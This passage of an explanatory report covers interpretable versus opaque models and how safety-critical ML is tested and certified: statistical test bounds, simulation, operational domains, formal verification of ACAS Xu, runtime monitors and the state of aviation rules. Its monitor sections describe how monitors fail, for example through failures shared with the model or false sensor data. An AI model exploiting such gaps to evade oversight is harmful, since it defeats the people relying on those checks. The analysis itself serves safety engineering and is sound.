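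Cynthia Rudin proposes that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require companies to report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be. A safety regulator could easily adopt the weaker rule, and the reports would show how much accuracy, if any, a company gains by using a black box.

### The case for tested models that nobody understands

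In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium for decades to stabilise mood, although its mechanism is still uncertain. Trials showed that such treatments helped, and patients would have suffered if doctors had waited for an explanation.

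Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this was false. London therefore considers careful testing a better basis for trust than a convincing explanation. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because doctors can understand it, some patients will get a wrong diagnosis that the more accurate one would have avoided.

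London argues that hospitals need more than a high accuracy score to justify using a model. On this view, regulators should restrict each model to the tasks it has been tested for, as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should compare the model with existing care in trials, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards.

The two sides draw different conclusions from a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in the data because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, but some of them might have died if a hospital had used the prediction to decide who could go home. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about the risk under normal care, and that the mistake would be using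 it for a decision nobody had tested it for.

A proper trial of the decision to send patients home would have exposed the problem, but perhaps only after patients with asthma had died. Someone who could read the model could have found the problem beforehand without putting anyone at risk. Understanding a model is therefore especially valuable before a trial, when it can keep a dangerous model from reaching patients.

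The comparison with drugs also has limits. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas a model's inputs depend on local scanners, record-keeping and staff habits. A supplier can also replace the model overnight. Test results for a model may therefore go out of date much faster than those for a drug.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that a preference for interpretable models is a "lethal prejudice". It argues that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that this preference is itself a reason for designers to build the interpretable system. A model that doctors refuse to use helps nobody, but their preference does not show that patients do better with the interpretable system, and doctors might change their minds if they saw good trial results.

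Rudin and London disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rudin's rule would allow a black box where no interpretable model performs as well, and London has no reason to reject an interpretable model that is just as accurate. They mainly disagree about cases where the interpretable model is somewhat less accurate. In those cases, the better choice depends on how large the difference is and whether interpretability helps people catch enough errors to make up for it.

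### What the model controls and what limits the harm

A third view is that how understandable a model must be depends on its use. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* cites a review which found that an accurate but opaque model can be acceptable for low-risk screening, while high-risk interventions need a full justification that people can interpret. The National Academies draw a related distinction between medical imaging, where many models advise a doctor who remains responsible for the patient, and many other safety-critical fields, where a company must show before deployment that its system is safe without human intervention.

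These distinctions are useful, but neither is enough on its own. A screening error can be fatal if it delays cancer treatment. A doctor who receives advice is an unreliable safeguard, since doctors in experiments corrected only about 40% to 67% of wrong outputs. A designer has to consider both how much harm an error could do and what would prevent that harm if nobody noticed the error.

A hospital could let an opaque model suggest which patient a nurse should visit first, provided that every patient still gets a visit within a safe time. A mistake matters much more if the model sets the dose of a blood-pressure drug. An opaque model might still be acceptable if the pump held too little of the drug to cause an overdose and an independent alarm detected falling blood pressure. Without such safeguards, the hospital would depend on the model being right in untested conditions, so it would have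 a much stronger reason to insist on a model that its engineers could inspect.

Designers can also divide the work so that people do not have to understand one large model. *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) proposes building systems from "primitives", small autonomous programs whose purpose and method people can easily understand. In its railway example, "select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor primitive because it combines many trade-offs. A better one would list the trains whose planned routes cross a blocked section during a given period. The dispatcher then sets priorities and decides which primitives to use.

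A dispatcher can check such a list against the timetable without knowing how the software produced it, so even an opaque program could do some of these small jobs. The method also keeps the dispatcher active instead of only watching. But Dettling and colleagues have not yet tested it, and many understandable parts may still interact unexpectedly. If the best solution depended on considering everything at once, the method would also lose part of a large model's advantage.

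### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

For tables of measurements, a readable model usually costs some accuracy, and recent progress in opaque models has probably increased the cost. Tables are the easiest case for readable models because each column already has a meaning, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. One popular type, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), learns a separate curve for each input and adds up their contributions:

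score = f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(kidney function) + …

An additive model can also include terms for pairs of inputs. A doctor can look at the kidney curve by itself and object if predicted risk falls as kidney function gets worse. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. They become less accurate when the outcome depends mostly on combinations of many inputs.

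*TabArena* (2025) ranked methods for tabular data by Elo, the rating system used in chess. The best EBM scored 1292, and the top method, a neural network called RealMLP, scored 1569. On the usual Elo scale, RealMLP would beat the EBM on about five datasets out of six. The difference in error was less stark. On average, the best method for each dataset had 14.4% less error than the EBM and 6.4% less than RealMLP.

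Opaque models have improved a lot since then. They now include tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained on a huge number of tables that can make predictions from a new one without further training. *TabTune* (2025) found that these models were typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, an older opaque method that combines many decision trees. In November 2026, *TabAbax* (2026) published a ranking of 99 methods on TabArena's 51 datasets, with foundation models at the top.

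In 2025, CatBoost, a type of boosted trees, ranked above the EBM, and the best method for each dataset had 7.6% less error than CatBoost on average. In the 2026 ranking, that figure was 20.6%. EBMs have therefore probably fallen further behind the best opaque models too, unless they improved much faster than CatBoost.

A company that wants a readable model should still choose one that predicts well. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were best at predicting quantities, such as a dose. Methods that force a model to be very small took much longer to train.

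Rudin objects that rankings like these test every method on the same unchanged table, whereas a real team can read its model, notice a problem in the data and correct it. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on unchanged data. Correcting the data improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models in the end were simple ones. Teams that build safety-critical systems often have time to work this way. Still, her claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth looks weaker for tables than it did in 2018, so a team should measure the difference in accuracy on its own data.

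Images and sound are harder because their individual numbers mean almost nothing. A ten-second heart recording at 4,000 measurements per second contains 40,000 numbers, and no doctor could say what the 12,000th should be. A model has to construct its own features from these numbers, and people find those features difficult to read.

Some researchers design image networks to be readable. Rudin describes one that classifies a bird by comparing its head, throat and feathers with parts of training photos. The network shows the user these matches and uses them to choose its answer. Such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lists several other methods that gained readability without losing accuracy. This evidence predates the large models of the last few years. The bird network is also only partly readable, because the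 user cannot see why it rates two patches of feathers as similar.

The most capable language models are all large neural networks, and nobody has built a set of readable rules that can do the same work. But an engineer who needs readable rules can often avoid using a language model, for instance by having nurses pick drug names from a fixed list instead of typing them.

How much accuracy is acceptable to give up for a readable model depends partly on how many errors the overseer catches. Suppose a readable model makes 100 dangerous errors over a year and an opaque one makes 86. If nurses catch half of the opaque model's errors, 43 reach patients. For the readable model to be just as safe, nurses would have to catch 57% of its errors.

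### Do explanations help people catch errors?

In most experiments, explanations did little to help people notice when a model was wrong, and sometimes they made people worse at it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 3,800 people in four experiments. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, but only some saw how the model calculated them. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

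People who saw the inner workings of the two-fact model were better at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people shown an opaque eight-fact model followed theirs. Everyone would have been more accurate, on average, if they had accepted the model's price.

The researchers chose the last apartment so that the model would overprice it. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see this calculation gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who could not. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices closer to the US median.

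The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment itself. In their third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a transparent model corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. (Deciding first did not help the physicians in the heart-sound trial.) In the fourth experiment, some people saw a message pointing out the apartment's unusual layout, and the harm from transparency essentially disappeared. A short warning that a case is unusual may therefore help an operator more than a full account of the calculation.

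The participants were members of the public with no professional training, and pricing apartments put no lives at risk. The experiment also did not test whether transparency helps designers. An engineer who saw that the model added $350,000 per bathroom could check how it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and fix the model before anyone used it.

Newer experiments with AI advice give similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, because people accepted more of the correct advice.

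*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people rely on the AI more, largely in cases where it was wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

How well explanations work also depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several kinds of support. On visual puzzles, people recovered from the AI's errors least often with written explanations and most often when they saw the AI's probabilities, although the differences were not statistically significant. On another task, explanations gave the best results whether the AI's advice was right or wrong.

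Studies of doctors are just as mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In two studies, explanations made clinicians trust the AI less when its advice was wrong, which is desirable for safety.

The type of explanation may account for part of the difference. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* Explanations that showed similar cases or named medical concepts were sometimes associated with better decisions. Maps that highlighted part of the image more often improved clinicians' opinion of the AI, but had no clear effect on their decisions. Ud Din and colleagues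 call the evidence "methodologically fragile" and rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias.

Explanations may fail to expose errors because they usually describe the facts a model used, while the error often comes from a false input or something the model left out. If a pump's pressure sensor slips and wrongly reads 60, the pump can report that it raised the dose because the pressure was 60. That explanation sounds reasonable and accurately describes how the pump chose the dose, but it relies on the same false reading.

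These experiments give little reason to expect that nurses would catch 57% of the readable model's 100 errors instead of 50%. The model's best chance of making up the difference is for engineers to find and remove some of the errors before it reaches the ward.

### Explanation and responsibility

Chiodo and colleagues argue that making an AI system easier for its user to understand can make it harder to decide who was responsible for a mistake. They reach this conclusion by comparing ways for a person and a machine to work together.

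When a machine works out a patient's dose in a dialogue with a nurse, the nurse sees intermediate steps, adds facts and can correct a mistake early. This makes the process easier to follow than if the machine only displayed a number. But every answer changes what the machine does next, so with 20 yes-or-no questions there are about a million possible dialogues (2²⁰). If the patient receives an overdose, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the cause was the nurse's seventh answer or the way the machine used it.

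If the nurse instead picks one dose from a finished menu, the investigator can easily see who chose what, which makes it easy to blame the nurse. But that would often be unfair, because the nurse may not have known how the machine produced the menu.

Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but their mathematics shows only that more exchanges allow more possible outcomes. The rest of their argument is legal and practical. A hospital could keep a complete record of the dialogue, and engineers could rerun the program with the seventh answer changed. That would sometimes settle the matter, but not if the new answer led the program to ask different questions, since nobody knows how the nurse would have answered them.

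They suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos cases. Some workers had developed cancer after exposure at several companies, and nobody could prove which company's asbestos had caused it. The courts made each employer pay in proportion to its share of the exposure, so one responsible for 30% paid 30% of the damages. A failed dialogue between a nurse and a machine has no exposure time to count, so a court would have to measure shares some other way. But the approach would at least prevent a manufacturer from escaping liability because its product's part in the failure couldn't be separated from the user's.

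### Looking inside the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also try to work out how existing black boxes compute their answers. They record the numbers that a network produces at each stage and look for patterns that correspond to something meaningful, such as a patient's age. Finding such a pattern does not prove that the network uses it, so researchers may alter the numbers and check whether the output changes as expected.

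*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) examined TabPFN, a family of tabular foundation models. It found interpretable structure in the numbers passed between layers, which suggests that the network follows organised steps. It also reported that there is "still very limited understanding" of how such models compute their predictions. Engineers who use one of these models for its accuracy therefore cannot yet get a full account of how it works.

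Even partial results can be useful to a safety engineer. Theis and colleagues describe a method that traces a prediction back through a network to the parts of the input that mattered most. It has exposed correct predictions made for the wrong reasons. If it shows that an x-ray model relies on the word "portable", engineers can cover the word and see whether the diagnosis changes. After an accident, it can also suggest what to investigate first.

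These methods cannot yet show that a model has no dangerous flaw. Suppose researchers could correctly explain a pump's behaviour in 99% of cases, and the hospital could tolerate one dangerous error in 10,000 decisions. That would leave 100 unexplained decisions in every 10,000, so the pump could far exceed the hospital's limit even if every explained decision were safe. Retraining can also change how a network works inside, so engineers would have to repeat the analysis after an update.

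Evidence from inside a model is much stronger when it reveals a problem than when it does not. If engineers find that a drug pump's model sets doses partly by ward number, they have good reason to stop using it until they know why. They still need to test the model just as thoroughly if they find nothing wrong.

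## How can an opaque model be shown to be safe enough?

Nobody can test an opaque model long enough to show that it meets the strictest safety targets. Engineers therefore combine several kinds of evidence, each too weak alone, and limit the harm the model can do when it is wrong. Aviation regulators have accepted this approach for minor advice to pilots, but not for functions whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

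### Why ordinary certification does not fit

American and European regulators accept a standard called DO-178C for software on aircraft. Engineers write down what the software must do, programmers write code to do it, and reviewers link each part of the code to a requirement. Testers then check that their tests have run all of the code. If some lines never run, either a test is missing or the lines serve no requirement. The standard demands more evidence when a failure could do more harm, from level D for minor effects up to level A for catastrophic ones. (Carmakers use the same letters in the opposite order.)

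Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this method breaks down for a trained network. The network's behaviour comes from numbers that a training program adjusted, and nobody can link one of those numbers to a requirement. Checking test coverage also becomes useless, because every input passes through all of the network's artificial neurons, so a single test can score 100%. If testers of a drug pump with ordinary software forgot to include a patient with very low blood pressure, the coverage report would show that the code for such patients never ran, but a report for a network would not reveal the missing test.

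Requirements are also a problem, because no engineer can write down which patterns of pixels make up a runway. Developers supply labelled pictures instead. The National Academies conclude that data are in effect the specification of a learned component. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

### How much a clean test record proves

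Engineers test ordinary flight software, but much of their confidence in its reliability comes from tracing and reviewing the code. When they cannot inspect the code this way, they have to rely more on tests, and simple arithmetic limits what tests can show.

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

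(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a pump makes a dangerous error in fewer than one decision in 10,000, a hospital needs about 30,000 decisions without one. If a single error occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the hospital needs about 47,000 decisions.

| Target | Testing needed without a failure | How long that takes |
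|---|---|---|
| One dangerous error in 10,000 pump decisions | 30,000 decisions | 104 days on one pump that decides every five minutes |
| The death rate on US roads | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars that never stop |
| One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years for one aircraft |

The road figure comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND assumed an average speed of 25 miles per hour. A large robotaxi fleet can drive that far, but only by carrying passengers before the evidence is complete. The aviation target remains out of reach, because even 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to meet it.

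These numbers are the most favourable ones. The 30,000 pump decisions cover only 104 days of treatment, perhaps for a few dozen patients on one ward, and consecutive decisions about the same patient are far from independent. The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. A new version of the model may behave differently, so the tester can't simply add its trials to the old ones.

### What simulation adds

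Simulation can make testing fast enough to be practical. If 10,000 computers each simulated 100 hours of flight per hour, they would complete three billion flight hours in about four months. Engineers can also simulate situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, such as a child running out from behind a parked lorry.

The result is reliable only if the simulator is accurate. Its programmers must decide how often each hazard occurs, how other people behave and what a camera records in heavy rain. Suppose they leave out a hazard that would destroy an aircraft once in 10 million flight hours. It alone would make the aircraft 100 times more dangerous than the target allows, yet it would not appear in any of the three billion simulated hours. The National Academies also warn of "sim-to-real shift", in which a model trained on simulated data performs worse on real data.

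Simulation is much better at finding failures than at ruling them out. When a model crashes in a simulator, engineers can investigate that specific failure, but passing every test mostly shows that the model can handle the situations its testers thought of.

### Limiting the conditions of use

Engineers can reduce the evidence needed by specifying the conditions in which the model may be used, called its operational design domain. For the pump, this might be adults within a certain weight range who have a working pressure sensor and receive no other drug that affects blood pressure. The hospital then needs evidence only for those patients, provided that a person or a system prevents the model from being used on others.

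EASA wants evidence that the tests leave no gaps inside the domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one method EASA suggests, which is to divide the domain into boxes and check that each contains enough data. Three conditions, such as weight, age and blood pressure, with ten ranges each, produce 1,000 boxes. Ten conditions produce 10 billion, most of which will be empty.

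The system must also notice when it has left the domain. Let *u* be the share of decisions that fall outside it, and *d* the share of these that a detector catches. The overall failure rate is then

(1 − u) × failure rate inside + u × (1 − d) × failure rate outside

Suppose the pump fails once in a million decisions inside its domain and once in 100 outside it, and that one decision in 1,000 falls outside. If the detector catches 95% of the decisions outside the domain, the overall failure rate is 1.5 in a million. If it catches only half, the rate is 6 in a million, and most failures occur in patients the pump was not designed to treat.

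A more sensitive detector would help, but it would also raise more false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary decisions, each pump will call a nurse needlessly about three times a day.

The National Academies point out that the detector may itself depend on machine learning. A car that may drive only on motorways in clear weather needs cameras to recognise fog, and the software that interprets the images will sometimes be wrong. Staying inside the domain is not enough either, because new things appear there, such as a type of vehicle that did not exist when the developers collected their data. Novelty detectors are meant to flag these, but a network learns to represent only the differences that mattered in training. If all the vehicles in the training data moved at similar speeds, for example, the network may not register an unusually fast one as new. Developers can test a detector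 on new objects they have thought of, but they cannot check before release whether those objects resemble the ones the detector will encounter in use.

### Evidence about data and training

If data are the specification, regulators can ask for evidence about the data. EASA calls this learning assurance. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well on inputs it has not seen. They must document where the data came from, keep the test data separate from the training data, and show that the model behaves the same after they move it from the training computers to the smaller ones on the aircraft.

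Average accuracy is poor evidence of safety because it can hide a dangerous weakness. A model that is right in 99.9% of cases could still be wrong one time in ten for 1% of patients, if all its errors fall in that group. The National Academies therefore recommend that developers list the situations the system will face and set a separate accuracy target for each. This takes a lot of data. To show an error rate below one in 1,000 in each of 200 situations, testers need 3,000 trials without an error per situation, or 600,000 in total.

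The National Academies also want a separate team to collect the test data, so that the developers' blind spots do not carry over into the tests. The testers should look for shortcuts as well. One model that was supposed to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Testers can detect this by changing the background and checking whether the model's answer changes.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, worries about relying too much on evidence of this kind. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it thinks the planned aviation standard for machine learning emphasises the development process over the finished model. The FAA would rather see measurements of the model itself, including its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. This concern is reasonable, since a careful team can still produce a bad model. But measurements depend on test data,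 so regulators also need to know how the developers chose those data.

### Proving limited properties

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, not just a sample of them. The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, and together the networks take up less than three megabytes.

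*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Each network has 300 internal nodes, and each node either passes on a positive number or outputs zero. If we know which nodes are passing numbers on, the rest is ordinary linear algebra. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The program searches for an input that would violate the property, and considers a node's two states separately only when it has to. If it can rule out every such input, the property holds.

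The program proved, for all 42 networks it checked, that they never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. It also found a case in which a network's output differed from the original table. One check of one network took 50 hours, and another hit its time limit. The program rounds numbers as it calculates, so its results fall slightly short of strict mathematical proof.

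Even proving these properties would not show that the aircraft avoids collisions, because each property concerns one piece of advice, while a collision depends on a series of turns. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to see whether a series of the networks' advice could lead to them. Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys immediately and an intruder that flies straight, they usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back.

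Random simulation was much worse at finding these cases. When the two aircraft were at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions. When they started at different altitudes, the same number of encounters produced an average of 0.07 collisions, so a tester would have had a 93% chance of seeing none. The encounters were spread evenly over all speeds and angles, so these figures are not estimates of the risk in real traffic.

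Bak and Tran did prove safety within a narrower range. Under their assumptions, no collision can occur if the aircraft flies at 680 to 820 miles per hour and the system rounds its inputs to fixed steps. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. But airliners usually cruise more slowly, and at 657 miles per hour the researchers found another collision. This shows that a proof about single answers establishes little about the safety of a whole flight. It does not show that later versions are unsafe, because the networks were an early prototype.

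Another approach is to correct the network's errors instead of proving that it has none. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) ran networks on every entry of the tables for two simplified collision-avoidance systems. The networks gave the right advice for 99.65% of entries in one system and 97.77% in the other. They stored the entries the networks got wrong in a small table that overrides the network, so the combination matches the original table on every entry. The combination takes up about 5 megabytes for the first system and 234 for the second, down from about 4,300.

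This guarantee covers only the values listed in the table, and a real aircraft's values will nearly always fall between them. The simplified system for horizontal turns also fixes both aircraft at one speed. A version for the full range of conditions would have more than a billion entries, and each of its parts would have about 20,000 times as many entries as in the simplified system. The combination is "correct" only in the sense that it agrees with the original table, so any mistake in the table remains.

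Both methods work because somebody can state the right answer in numbers. For a camera, engineers would have to define mathematically what it means for an image to contain a pedestrian. The National Academies say nobody knows how to do this, and that existing proof methods do not scale to large networks. Researchers can prove that certain tiny changes to an image don't change the model's answer, but such a proof doesn't help if the original answer is wrong.

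### Withholding an answer

A model can avoid some errors by giving no answer when its confidence is low. Suppose a pump's model is wrong once in 100 decisions, and the lowest-confidence 5% of its decisions contain 80% of its errors. If the pump passes those decisions to a nurse, the error rate among the rest falls to about one in 475. Each pump will send about 14 requests a day, so the hospital has to employ enough people to answer them.

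This works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right, so the National Academies want learned components to be calibrated. Engineers check calibration on data that resemble the expected conditions, but conditions can change. If only 40% of the errors then fell among the least certain decisions, the error rate among the remaining decisions would be about one in 160.

Withholding an answer is useful only if there is something safe to do instead. If a model declines to read a scan, a radiologist can read it, but a car at motorway speed must act immediately. The National Academies therefore recommend that systems respond to uncertainty by acting more cautiously and gathering information. If a car's software cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car can slow down and look again from closer up. A pump could take a second measurement before it changes the dose.

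### A monitor that can take over

A runtime monitor is a simple, separately checked program that overrides a complex model when the model leaves safe limits. Engineers can write the monitor in ordinary code and trace every line to a requirement, even if they do not understand the model.

A good monitor makes testing far easier. Suppose the target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and the monitor misses one in every 100,000 unsafe commands. The model can then issue an unsafe command once every 10,000 hours and still meet the target. Showing that it does so no more often than that takes 30,000 hours without an unsafe command, which 100 aircraft could fly in less than two weeks.

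The calculation assumes that the model and the monitor fail independently. If 1% of the model's unsafe commands have a cause that also stops the monitor from detecting them, those commands alone lead to one catastrophe per million hours, 1,000 times the target rate. The monitor's reliability in other cases then hardly matters.

Manheim gives an example of a monitor for self-driving cars, a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The model may drive as it likes as long as the car can stop in time if the car in front brakes as hard as physically possible. In simplified form, the smallest safe gap is

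v × t + v² / (2a) − u² / (2A)

where *v* is the car's speed, *t* its reaction time and *a* its braking, and *u* and *A* are the speed and hardest braking of the car in front. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), the reaction time is half a second, *a* is 6 metres per second squared and *A* is 8, the gap must be

15 + 75 − 56 = 34 metres

If the model steers the car closer than the minimum safe distance, the monitor takes over and brakes. The monitor needs no information about how the model makes its decisions. If all cars obeyed the full set of rules and the assumptions held, they would never collide.

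But the assumptions may be false. If the car's brakes are worn and achieve only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs a gap of 71 metres. The monitor will still accept 34 metres, and if the car in front brakes hard, the two will collide at about 37 miles per hour. The monitor also needs data on where the car in front is. If it uses the same camera as the model, and the camera's software classifies a white lorry as sky, both programs will treat the road as clear. A separate radar would make this less likely.

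The monitor also cannot catch any danger that its rule leaves out. A car can keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead while passing a stopped school bus in the opposite lane. Engineers can add a rule about school buses, but the monitor then has to recognise a school bus, which requires the kind of model it was meant to check.

The simpler system that takes over must be safe too. Braking for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a rear-end crash, which is why Uber's engineers delayed hard braking in their test cars. Stopping the blood-pressure pump could kill the patient, so the monitor would have to return the pump to the last rate a nurse approved and sound an alarm.

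Manheim observes that engineers can prove a limit like the one for following distance only where they fully understand how the system behaves. Elsewhere they can use a circuit breaker, named after the rules that limit how far prices can move on financial markets. A circuit breaker could stop a pump from raising the dose by more than 20% in an hour, whatever the reason. Such a limit is easy to build, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because a 20% rise could still be dangerous for some patients.

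His own proposal, the safety envelope, lies between the two. It is dynamic, meaning people change its limits as conditions change. A doctor could lower a patient's maximum rate when kidney function gets worse. A regulator or an industry group could set the limits instead of the company that runs the model. Manheim wrote in 2018 that he knew of no such system, and he called the idea a stopgap. It lets people work at their own speed, but it won't stop a danger that develops faster than they can change the limits.

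### Where the rules stand

The National Academies found in 2025 that current machine-learning components "fall short of safety-critical standards", mainly because training favours common situations over rare ones and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all conditions. The report calls for new engineering methods, and for machine-learning systems that keep detecting new situations and retraining on them.

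EASA has published two sets of proposals since then. The first, NPA 2025-07, appeared on November 10, 2025. It responds to the EU's AI Act and covers assistance to humans and human-AI teaming. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these general requirements to the rules for each part of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it is deliberately limiting how critical an AI system's function may be at first, and that safety-related systems may not keep learning while in service. Developers can still retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled process.

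EASA released the second document, Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, on June 3, 2026. It adds guidance on advanced automation and on more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) describes it as a step towards future rules, so companies do not yet have to follow it. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about its opening chapters, reports an unusual proposal to let developers meet requirements one level lower than normal if their AI system makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This could encourage useful systems, but a company would first have to show the overall benefit, and the same 3/n limit applies to showing it for rare accidents.

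The standard that would give aircraft makers detailed guidance on machine learning is late. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has worked on machine learning since 2019. An older EUROCAE page gave a target date of December 31, 2025 for the standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave a later date of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's current page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026.

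The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will apply to functions up to level C, so companies cannot use it for functions at level A or B. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262, which was written for conventional electronics. Developers of self-driving vehicles can also use UL 4600, a standard for writing a safety case, which is a structured argument that supports each safety claim with evidence. For functional safety in general, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a technical report, TR 5469, in 2024. It offers guidance instead of binding requirements, and the two bodies have been developing a fuller specification, TS 22440,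 to follow it.

### What regulators accept now

The clearest example of an accepted network is a small one developed by Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that it meets the rules, including a description of its operational design domain, its training data and its test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the function belongs to level D because a pilot always decides whether to follow its recommendations. According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have shown that a system that recognises runway signs could be compatible with the usual process up to level C, which is stricter.

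No agreed route exists for levels A and B, which include functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft, such as flying it when there is no reliable backup. EASA will not initially accept learned components at these levels. It also does not automatically lower the requirements for a model just because the model is one part of a larger system, so a company cannot assume that adding a monitor will lower them.

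Robotaxis already use opaque models for work that can kill people when it goes wrong. Their neural networks recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, and much of the public evidence for their safety comes from crash records collected after release. Robotaxis and aircraft systems are treated differently partly because people are used to different levels of safety on the road and in the air. A robotaxi is compared with human drivers, while a new aircraft system has to match the record of one of the safest forms of transport.

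The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks aviation regulators are already too permissive. It told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses on aircraft and that humans must remain the only decision-makers. Taken literally, this would exclude a large network even if a monitor made its errors harmless. The association is more convincing when it warns that a system may stop working properly at the edge of its domain without alerting the user, since developers cannot fully test for this before release.

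Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that manufacturers will have to certify the same model twice if the FAA and EASA do not agree on a method, and that the cost will keep useful systems off aircraft. Agreement between the regulators would not solve the technical problem, though. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American report on three years of research, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Christensen and colleagues cite a literature review that found no single method sufficient at all levels.

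The first edition of ED-324 also leaves out human factors, which a separate EUROCAE report is to cover. The gap is awkward because the first networks regulators accept are those that advise a person. The altitude network's mistakes carry little risk as long as pilots notice bad recommendations or following them only wastes fuel. Where bad advice could do more harm, a developer would also need evidence of how often pilots reject it.

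## What must an overseer be able to do, and how is that secured?

Other fields besides aviation also lack evidence of how often people reject a machine's bad advice. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and lists what overseers must be able to do. It doesn't specify how often they must catch errors or set any other measure of how well they must do their job, so an organisation that wants to know whether its overseers are effective has to find out for itself.

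### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the Act applies to providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that overseers must be able to do:

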